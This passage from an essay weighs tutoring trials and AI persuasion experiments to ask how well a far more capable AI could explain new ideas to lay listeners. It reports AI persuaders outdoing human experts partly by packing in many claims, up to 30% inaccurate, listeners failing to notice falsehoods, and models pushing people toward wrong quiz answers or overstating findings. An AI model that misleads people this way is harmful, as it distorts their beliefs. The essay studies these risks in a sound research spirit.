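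The system would probably gain little by inventing a more compact language for the hour. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that limit how much information the earlier parts of a message carry about the later ones. These codes divided messages into separate parts, much as language divides them into words and phrases. Real languages also scored lower on this measure than artificial alternatives. Ordinary language therefore seems well suited to a listener who must process speech piece by piece. She would also have to learn any new language before she could benefit from it.

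### Pictures, models, questions and years of teaching

A picture doesn't avoid the limit on speech, because very little of what the eye takes in reaches conscious thought. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and suggest showing how little detail people retain by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene in front of them. The treasurer might similarly glance at a cross-section of the glacier and feel that she had taken in all of it, when she had retained very little.

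A diagram helps mainly by staying on the table, so she doesn't have to keep the channels in mind while she thinks about pressure, and by showing at once where everything is, which could take several sentences to say. It seems fair to count a labelled diagram as part of explaining through language, because words tell her what to look at and what it means. It seems fair to count gestures and tone of voice too, but the bits-per-second figures for speech leave them out, and nobody knows how much they add. *Quantifying the speech-gesture relation with massive multimodal datasets* notes that the exact information structure of human communication is still a matter of conjecture.

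An interactive model can reduce how much the treasurer has to work out in her head. Suppose the system gives her a simulated glacier with a slider for meltwater. She guesses what will happen, moves the slider, and sees whether she was right. A wrong guess shows her what to ask about. If the system tells her what to try and why the ice responds as it does, the model is an aid to explanation. If she just plays with it until she can predict surges, she has learned by experiment. If she can predict them only with the model in front of her, she has gained a useful tool without understanding the idea.

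Questions are part of explaining through language, and a short one can make a long explanation unnecessary. A speaker might ask his listener whether she knows why cars skid on wet roads. Her "yes" carries at most one bit, but it lets him skip a five-minute explanation, which at lesson pace is 800 words, or about 4,000 bits. Her own questions can save even more time, because they may reveal a gap that he would never have thought to ask about.

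Giving a listener two lessons at once would not help, because people can follow only one conversation at a time. A direct link between the listener's brain and the system probably would not help either, and the system would no longer be explaining through language. Zheng and Meister predict that such links will also carry only about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can handle. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* likewise suggests that the rate at which people form their next thought may grow more slowly than the number of electrodes.

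Years of teaching are by far the most powerful way around the limit. Ten hours a week for 40 weeks a year comes to 2,000 hours in five years, enough to read about 29 million words at Brysbaert's average speed. The larger gain is that *K* grows. Every concept the treasurer masters makes later explanations shorter and gives her another chunk to think with, so by the end she may need only the glaciologist's nine words. Even so, total learning is limited, and Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

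The system's advantage in explaining an idea may therefore depend on how much time both speakers have. Suppose an idea takes 2,000 hours to learn from the best human course and 500 from the system's. After one hour, neither listener could use it. After 500 hours, only the system's listener could, and after 2,000 hours both could. A long course also gives a speaker far more choices than an hour does, because the speaker decides which concepts the listener will have later on. That could give a superintelligence more room to improve on human teaching, although people have already spent generations improving the standard courses. But after a five-year course, the treasurer would no longer be a lay listener, so even a great success would not show that the system could explain the idea to the public.

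## What experiments on teaching and lay writing show

Measurements of intake show the most the treasurer could absorb in an hour, but not how much of that hour a good explainer wastes. Experiments on teaching give better evidence of this, because researchers can give similar pupils different teachers and then test the pupils. If good human teachers waste a lot of time, some other teacher, human or machine, should be able to do much better with the same pupils.

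### Bloom's two standard deviations

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that human tutoring improved pupils' results by an effect size of 2. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation of the results. Suppose a class averages 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. Tutoring with an effect size of 2 would raise the average to 90, so a typical tutored pupil would beat about 98% of the untutored class.

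Most experiments have found much smaller gains. In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (2012), the computer scientist VanLehn presents the results of his 2011 review comparing human tutors with several kinds of software. Answer-based programs respond only to a pupil's final answer. Step-based programs give hints and feedback on each line of working, and substep-based programs can also discuss the reasoning behind a line.

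| Comparison | Number of results | Average effect size | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based program against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based program against no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human tutor against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Substep-based against step-based program | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
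| Human tutor against step-based program | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human tutor against substep-based program | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

In the imaginary class, a human tutor would raise the average from 60 to about 72, a step-based program to about 71 and an answer-based one to about 65.

Bloom's figure may be so high because his tutored pupils had to reach 90% on each unit before they moved on. In an earlier talk, *What does the Interaction Plateau imply for Lifelong Learning Companions?*, VanLehn points out that pupils who were taught as a class but had to reach 80% also gained a full standard deviation. He credits the thresholds rather than the tutors. A threshold makes pupils keep working on whatever they haven't learned, so it can raise results even if nobody explains anything better. The treasurer has only an hour, which leaves little time for that extra work.

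### The interaction plateau

VanLehn found that pupils learn more when a tutor can respond to them more closely, but only up to a point, which he calls the interaction plateau. Results improve from no tutoring to answer-based programs and again to step-based ones, then level off, even with a human tutor. Human tutors did beat step-based programs by 0.21 on average, but only three of the ten results were statistically reliable. The rows of the table come from different sets of studies, which is probably why substep-based programs look worse than step-based ones when each is compared with no tutoring, but slightly better when the two are compared directly.

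The plateau suggests that there is a low limit to how much explanation can help. A human tutor can invent an analogy on the spot and answer almost any question, while a step-based program can give only the hints written for it. If that flexibility adds so little, an even more flexible tutor might not add much either.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments that VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues published in 2007. Students in the main conditions worked through the same tasks, and the conditions differed only in what happened when a student got a step wrong or left it out. Some students talked with an expert human tutor, some had a typed conversation with a program, and others read a prepared text. They all learned about the same amount. VanLehn concludes that learning depends on the content of a correction rather than its form. He suggests that a short text is enough because course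 authors make each step small enough for an ideal student to manage, so a student who gets stuck is close to the right idea and keen to learn it.

But students who had not yet studied physics did better with human tutors than with the prepared text when the material was written for students who had. VanLehn thinks human tutors do better when the material is so far beyond a student that she rarely understands the written hints. The treasurer is in a similar position, because nobody has divided the account of the glacier into steps she can manage. The plateau therefore appears where a course author has already done much of the explaining. It is good evidence that a more capable speaker would deliver a well-designed course only a little better, but much weaker evidence about how well he could design one.

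### What human tutors do with an hour

Software may also match human tutors because human tutors are not very good. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a review of studies of tutoring, reports that tutors rarely ask questions that would reveal a pupil's misconceptions, so they rarely know what those are. They tend to follow a fixed sequence of tasks from easy to hard, moving on once the pupil has got two or three problems right. Few use more sophisticated methods, such as showing a pupil that her answer leads to an absurd conclusion.

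Pupils do little to make up for this. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students preparing for an important course asked only about 3.3 nontrivial questions an hour. Tutors often ask "Do you understand?", but the answers are least reliable from the pupils who most need help. In one study, 45% of good learners' remarks about their own understanding were negative, compared with 15% of poor learners' remarks.

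The experiments that VanLehn describes give mixed support to the idea that a system with a better model of its listeners would have a large advantage over human tutors, who learn little about their pupils. When Wittwer and colleagues told tutors which correct ideas their pupils had not yet mastered, the tutoring became more effective. But when Sleeman and colleagues gave tutors detailed information about pupils' misconceptions, the tutors typically taught the same way and got no better results. Teaching the correct idea again seemed enough for most pupils. Siler and VanLehn found that tutors who worked with the same student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who kept changing students.

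These findings fit Barak's suggestion that a relatively simple rule captures most of what anyone can usefully predict. A tutor may need to know only what the pupil doesn't know, not what the pupil wrongly believes instead. But the tutors might have ignored the extra information because they didn't know how to use it, and a more capable mind might know how.

Experienced tutors also behave differently from novices who know the subject equally well. Novices explain more and switch sooner from discussion to a short lecture, while experts let the pupil do as much of the work as possible. Some novices prompt so much that their pupils make fewer mistakes and learn less. These are differences in method rather than measured differences in results, and VanLehn claims in his talk on the plateau that ordinary and expert tutors produce about the same gains.

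Experience is also not the same as ability. Researchers could compare teachers who score high and low on reasoning tests, but schools don't assign these teachers to pupils at random. Researchers can randomly assign AI tutors, which also differ more in ability than teachers do.

### Human tutors with an AI to draft for them

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a language model that Google trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi's online mathematics platform, which offered help when they got the first question of a unit wrong. For 91 pupils, this was always a prewritten hint. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. In each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages alone or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor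 to approve, edit or replace.

| Outcome after the help | Prewritten hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two outcomes could not show much benefit from a better tutor, because pupils with a human tutor already succeeded more than 90% of the time. The third is a better measure because the next unit covered a new topic that built on the last one. Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better on this outcome after chats that LearnLM had drafted. Under the team's statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points, and a 93.6% probability that LearnLM with a supervisor was better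 than a human alone. The result is promising, but the advantage could easily be very small.

Because human tutors supervised LearnLM, the trial compared tutors working alone with tutors helped by an AI. The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. About 44% of the edits adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. Without a supervisor, some of these pupils might have given up, and LearnLM might have done worse than a human tutor alone.

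Supervision could also have hidden part of the AI's advantage. The same tutors worked in both kinds of chat, and three of the five the team interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. One had started asking pupils what made them think an answer was right, rather than trying to identify the misconception herself. If tutors asked such questions when they worked alone, the difference between the two kinds of chat would have shrunk.

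### Whether stronger models teach better

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, tested AI tutors without human supervision in a much larger trial, which the company Handshake AI funded. The participants were 2,383 adults with a median age of 21. They took a 27-question test modelled on the GRE, an exam that many graduate schools use for admissions, in either mathematics or verbal reasoning. They then reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes, spent an hour in one of three conditions, and took a second test with new questions of matching difficulty. Because 86 people did both subjects, there were 2,469 sessions:

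- In 2,139 sessions, an AI tutor planned a lesson, wrote practice problems and taught by typed chat.
- In 140 sessions, an experienced human tutor taught by video call.
- In 190 sessions, which served as the control, participants watched videos that had nothing to do with the GRE.

After adjustment for starting scores, participants with a human tutor gained 14.9 percentage points and those in the control group gained 7.8. The control group presumably improved through practice and reviewing its mistakes. Participants with an AI tutor gained 6.15 points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two more correct answers out of 27, while those with a human tutor gained 7.04 points more than the control group.

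Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, so Northcutt and colleagues also tested for equivalence. They counted AI and human tutoring as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 0.25 standard deviations of zero, or 4.09 points either way. AI tutoring was 0.58 points worse, with an interval from −2.18 to +1.03, so it met this criterion (p = 0.015). But 4.09 points is more than half of what human tutoring added, and the interval they found is still consistent with AI tutoring providing nearly a third less benefit.

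The 140 sessions also provide less information about the human tutors than their number might suggest, because only nine people taught each subject and 102 of the sessions were linked by shared tutors or students. The overall result held when the researchers removed students who had done both subjects, and when they removed each human tutor in turn. But for verbal reasoning alone, the trial did not establish equivalence, and AI tutors were 2.19 points behind. For mathematics alone, the conclusion depended on which statistical model the researchers used.

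The comparison among the AI tutors is the most direct evidence on whether greater ability makes a better teacher. Twelve of them taught both subjects. They ranged from Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, which cost about 7 cents a session to run, to GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost about $21. Students' gains ranged from 12.1 points with Gemini 3.6 Flash to 16.0 with Opus 4.8 set to reason at length. Gemma's students gained 13.1 points and GPT-5.5 Pro's gained 15.7.

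The trial found no reliable difference among the twelve (p = 0.755 after a correction for multiple tests). Their average gains had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but sampling error alone would have produced about 1.2, so nearly all of the spread could be due to chance.

Moderate differences between tutors could still exist. Each tutor's average has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so two tutors had to differ by about 3.3 points, nearly half of what human tutoring added, for a simple comparison between them to be statistically reliable. There are also faint signs that ability helps. Opus 4.8 did 2.4 points better when it reasoned at length than when it didn't, and more expensive tutors tended to produce larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.38). With so few tutors and such wide margins, both results could easily be due to chance.

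Human experts could tell the AI tutors apart much more clearly. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 other GRE tutors make 2,028 comparisons between pairs of lesson plans for the same student, without knowing which models had written them. The experts judged, for example, whether a plan dealt with the student's mistakes, put the most useful concepts first and contained correct practice problems. They tended to prefer plans by Anthropic's Opus models. Yet students of Opus 5, the newest of these, gained 12.6 points, ranking it tenth of the twelve. Students of GPT-5.4 mini disputed the marking of about 11% of the mathematics practice problems they answered, and still gained 13.0 points across the two subjects. Either plan quality makes little difference within an hour, or experts look for qualities that don't affect how much students learn.

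Slow replies probably don't explain why the strongest models failed to stand out, at least not by reducing how much students practiced. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply and GPT-5.4 mini 1.9 seconds. In mathematics sessions, replies that took ten seconds longer were associated with 5.19 fewer messages from the student. Ten more messages were associated with 0.52 more correct practice problems, and ten more correct problems with 5.62 more points on the final test. If all these links were causal, the 29-second difference between the two models would lower a student's score by only about 0.4 points.

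### What the equal gains could mean

These results could mean that tutors have nearly reached the ceiling for a one-hour lesson. The test had plenty of room for higher scores, since the average student got just under half of the answers right before the lesson and a little over 60% after it. A tutor who doubled the benefit of human tutoring would have added another 7 points, a difference that would have been easy to detect in this trial. The best estimate for any AI tutor is 1.1 points above the human average. So the trial is good evidence that none of these models was vastly better than a human tutor at this task, though some may have been a little better.

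The students' gains may not have depended much on the quality of the explanations. GRE students need practice as well as understanding, and Northcutt and colleagues had no group that only worked through practice problems. If practice produced most of the gains, a brilliant explanation and an ordinary one could have led to almost the same score. A better test would use an idea that listeners couldn't work out through practice, and then give them transfer problems.

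An hour may also be too short for differences to appear. A tutor who finds a student's deepest misunderstanding might raise her score only slightly that day but save her weeks of confusion later. Neither trial followed students long enough to test this. LearnLM's advantage appeared only when pupils reached a new topic, which is consistent with the idea, but the advantage is uncertain.

The models also differed much more in general ability than in knowledge of what they had to teach. GRE mathematics goes no further than a second course in high-school algebra, so a tutor that can solve research problems has little extra to say. An able model may even do too much of the student's thinking, like the novice tutors who prompt too much. Northcutt and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which AI help without safeguards improved students' performance in mathematics practice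 but reduced it when they later worked without help.

The trial gave its AI tutors only brief instructions on how to teach, and it didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The systems it compared may all have been about as good at teaching as an experienced human. The lack of a clear trend among them counts in favour of a low ceiling, since that is the result a low ceiling would lead us to expect. But a trend from small models to large ones is a poor guide to how well a mind far more capable than any of them would teach.

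These lessons differ from the treasurer's case mainly because they all covered familiar material, for which human tutors and language models can both borrow well-tried explanations. Any advantage a much more capable mind has should be larger when the idea is new, like the system's account of the glacier. Researchers could test this by giving human and AI tutors the same unpublished scientific result and an hour to prepare, then seeing how well their listeners could use what they learned.

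### Explanations for lay readers

*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared articles by professional fact-checkers with articles by three older language models, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. The researchers showed 99 American adults five pairs of articles each, without telling them that AI had written one article in each pair. Both articles in a pair addressed the same false claim about COVID-19 and were of similar length. About 62% of responses favoured the AI's article for clarity, and similar shares favoured it for completeness and persuasiveness.

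Readers liked the AI articles' clear structure and neutral tone, but the AI articles scored as harder to read on standard formulas and used less evidence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an article that looks professional may seem complete even when it lacks nuance or rigour. They asked which article readers preferred but didn't test what readers had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's two physics videos show how much preference and understanding can differ. The comparison may also have been unfair to the fact-checkers, because their articles averaged 765 words and it used only those of 250 to 400 words.

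Pardos and Bhandari (2024) measured learning from written mathematics hints by ChatGPT and by human tutors and found equivalent gains, according to the title of their paper, which Northcutt and colleagues cite. A hint is much shorter than an article and helps with a problem the reader is already trying to solve, so this result may not carry over to someone reading about glaciers for the first time.

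A reader can also understand every word of an explanation and still take away a different claim from the one the writer intended. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied generics, which are general statements without words such as "some" or "most". An example is "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions on five-point scales, including how broadly each applied and how credible it was. They also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

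Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generic statements as applying less broadly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. If a scientist tells the treasurer that "glaciers surge when water builds up beneath them", he may mean the few glaciers he has studied, while she thinks of all glaciers, including the one above her town. The language models ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the statements as broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points.

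When Peters and colleagues asked how to report a single finding that a treatment worked, 64% of the human participants preferred a sentence beginning "This study suggests", and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, partly on the grounds that non-experts would find it easiest to interpret. The generic may well be easier to read, but readers who take it to cover everyone will believe something the study didn't show.

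This is some evidence that current models would mislead lay readers about how far a finding applies, but weaker evidence that they model their listeners poorly. Peters and colleagues asked the models for their own ratings, not for predictions of how a layperson would rate the same sentence. A model that reads a sentence too broadly could still predict how a layperson would read it, and add the word "some" to prevent a misreading. The ratings also measured how people interpreted single sentences, not whether they could use a finding to solve a new problem.

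## What experiments on persuasion show

Experiments on persuasion are only indirect evidence about explanation, because a voter can change her mind about a policy without understanding it any better. Persuasion can also fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A town treasurer might understand why a glacier threatens a road and still vote against moving the road because she thinks the town can't afford it.

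Persuaders and explainers both have to get something across to a layperson in words and in limited time. Researchers have studied persuasion on a much larger scale than explanation, in one case with more than 30 times as many participants as the StudentBench trial of AI tutors. They have compared small models with large ones and novices with world champions, so their results give some idea of how much more a speaker achieves as his ability grows.

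### Bigger models and single messages

An early large test found that ability added little to persuasiveness once a writer was competent. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. They then asked 25,982 American adults for their opinions on the issues. Some had first read one of these messages, some had read one by a human researcher, and the rest had read nothing.

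A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's size, with each doubling adding roughly 0.9 points on the fitted line. That line may overstate the largest models' gains. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, the strongest models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), though they probably had at least 40 times as many. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, reports that on the best-fitting curve, a model ten times larger than the largest in the study would gain less than one point.

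The researchers then looked for what made the larger models more persuasive. They found that a model's persuasiveness was reliably predicted by a score for whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, but not by the messages' length, readability or use of moral or emotional language. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 persuaded almost nobody, and the strongest models already scored 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness.

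This resembles tic-tac-toe, where a competent player cannot get any better. But the researchers could not assign coherence to models at random, so they could not be sure that coherence explained the whole difference. They also had not trained any of the models to persuade. And a fixed message of about 200 words gives its writer no chance to find out what the reader thinks, though a more capable mind might gain most from doing so.

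### From messages to conversations

A persuader can change people's opinions more through conversation than through a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models argued for positions on hundreds of political issues. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4o, the difference was 41%.

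Larger models were again more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Hackenburg and colleagues put the baseline for the leading models of the time at 10.6 points, so ten times the computation would make them about 15% more persuasive, and a hundred times about 30%.

Size is only a rough measure of ability, though. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points. They differed in post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. If better post-training can add three points without a larger model, the earlier version was well below the limit of how persuasive a model can be.

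The 2025 experiments also tested a rough version of the idea that a more capable speaker could draft many explanations and choose the best. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the listener's opinion most, and the system sent that one. This selection added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point opinion change that open models achieved without it, but only about 0.6 points to the 9.8 that commercial models achieved.

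Commercial models gained little, so either their candidate replies were nearly equally good or the second model couldn't tell which were better. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose between. A speaker who could think of more varied replies and better predict their effects might gain much more from the same search.

Knowing more about the listener helped even less. The researchers told some models what the listener thought at the start and why, and trained others on conversations that also included facts such as age, gender and party. These methods added only 0.43 points on average to a baseline of 8.5. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reports that GPT-4, when given personal data about its opponents, won 64.4% of the debates with a clear winner. But that figure compares an AI with humans, whereas the 0.43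 points are the difference between AI persuaders with and without the personal information.

The result shows that information such as a listener's age and party adds little for models like these. This is some evidence against the idea that understanding a listener better makes a large difference. But age and party reveal little about which facts she has misunderstood, and every model could learn more from her replies during the conversation. The result doesn't show how much a speaker would gain from knowing exactly where a listener's reasoning goes wrong.

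Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Asking the model to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's values did worse than the simple instruction. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 models across three elections and also found that appeals to information made models more persuasive.

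Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. They tested seven recent models on immigration and the minimum wage in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, the instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 but slightly raised the effect of the other three models. All the models persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. On immigration, a conversation with an AI increased support by 20.3 points on average, and a video advertisement increased it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the AI typically wrote more than 600 words.

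It is less clear whether the cleverest models persuade best. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 report on the risks of advanced models, cites an experiment on nine controversial topics in which models' general capability correlated strongly with their success at persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, however, Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a difficult expert exam. Even a strong correlation would not mean that the gains are large, since persuasiveness could rise steadily but very slowly with ability.

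### Debaters, canvassers and AI

Until 2026, most comparisons between AI and human persuaders used ordinary people or short written messages. *This House Debates AI* instead ran 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters, and the model won 51.2% of them. But judges scored the debates for quality, and a debater can score well without changing anyone's mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of mind in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three, the persuaders argued about British policy issues:

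| Persuader | Number of people | Selection and preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Two further sessions of 4 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
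| AI | | Instructed to use information | About 13.9 points |

To motivate the humans, the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best debaters, canvassers and selected laypeople. The debaters included four world champions and helped choose the issues. Canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, came within four points of it.

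Coached champion debaters were about twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so ability clearly matters among humans. But people within the same group differed much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to +2.5), which could easily be chance.

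In the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI averaged 6.4 turns of about 55 words, or some 350 words in all, while the coached debaters averaged 4.7 turns of about 59 words, or nearly 280. The AI was therefore no more persuasive despite writing about a quarter more words, and it may have been slightly less persuasive per word.

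### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI won because it could fit more facts into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims, while the AI held to human limits made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans.

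The listeners' ratings also fit this account. When the researchers limited the AI, its ratings for strength of argument and for how much the listener learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Its ratings for making the listener feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by about half as much.

But the R² of 0.89 describes the averages of 13 groups, so it doesn't mean that counting claims would predict how a particular listener reacts. The limit on the AI also changed several things at once, because shorter messages contain less detail and slower ones leave the listener waiting. In the earlier study of conversations, which covered far more conditions, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation between them. Telling a model to rely on information can also make it less persuasive, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-4.1.

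It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make a case look strong. Or listeners may care about different arguments, so a speaker who makes many is more likely to include one that matters to a given listener. In that case, sending 37 claims partly makes up for not knowing the listener, and a speaker who knew which three would persuade her could leave out the other 34.

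Accuracy seemed to matter less than quantity. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation between the groups, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. Listeners were also bad at telling when a persuader was misinforming them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with listeners' feeling that he had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

False claims may be a by-product of trying to say a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. But when they told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. Making things up therefore doesn't seem to be what makes the AI persuasive, though a speaker who aims only to persuade has little reason to avoid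 it.

### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

Most of these experiments test political opinions, which usually can't be marked right or wrong, so they can't distinguish informing people from only persuading them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz of two-choice questions instead. Human persuaders and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade quiz takers to choose a given answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading them.

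Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. Claude's lead was therefore 3.5 percentage points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, which might suggest that it was mainly better at misleading people.

That comparison is slightly unfair to Claude, because human persuaders arguing for the right answer succeeded so often that only 14.9 points were left to gain. Claude gained 23% of those points, and 16% of the 64.6 points available when arguing for wrong answers. But Claude clearly had an advantage over the humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, so its success is poor evidence that people understood the questions better. Claude also became less persuasive as people answered more questions with it, while the human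 persuaders did not.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. The 2026 experiments don't support this as a general explanation. The AI in those experiments used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

An experiment on political knowledge comes closer to testing explanation. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British adults to research political topics with either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount. On the researchers' scale, doing research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and using a chatbot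 added 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to +0.13). Given that interval, the chatbot could be anywhere from about a third less effective than the search engine to about 50% more effective.

The chatbot group finished in about 18 minutes rather than 20. In a further trial, GPT-4o informed people roughly as well when the researchers told it to be persuasive as when they didn't. These models were older than most of those in the 2026 experiments, and believing a true statement is easier than using it. Still, the trial provides no evidence that a fluent conversational partner helps laypeople learn much more than they could find for themselves.

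### Donations and lasting effects

AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, 2,888 people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

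The advantage of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) is proportionally far larger than the AI's lead in changing opinions. But this experiment didn't include an AI limited to human length and speed, so it doesn't show whether Claude chose better arguments or just made more of them. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is also easier than voting to move a road.

In September 2026, the researchers again asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions, typically about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4) was small but probably real. The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a similar follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither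 Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

So most of the AI's advantage disappeared, though no faster than the humans' effect did. The follow-up doesn't show whether people remembered any of the arguments. Someone may keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, or remember the reasons and change her mind because of something she read later. If the treasurer had understood the glacier, she should be able to work out much of the explanation again ten months later, but asking her opinion would not reveal whether she could.

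### What the tie does and doesn't settle

People who expect a low ceiling on persuasion can cite the tie between the AI and human debaters at human length and speed. The AI was trained on far more text than any debater had read and could recall it instantly, yet it was no more persuasive in 350 words. In the 2024 study, which used messages of about 200 words, the largest models were little more persuasive than much smaller ones that could write coherently. Barak and Edelman's scepticism about social manipulation looks reasonable if it means that extra intelligence makes each sentence only slightly more persuasive.

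The other side can point out that nobody in a real conversation would limit the AI to 55 words every minute and a half. The unrestricted AI typically wrote around 1,900 words per conversation. Reading that takes about eight minutes at an average speed, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so listeners had time to read it all. A speaker who can use the time that a human spends typing has a real advantage, and the results show that this can add four points.

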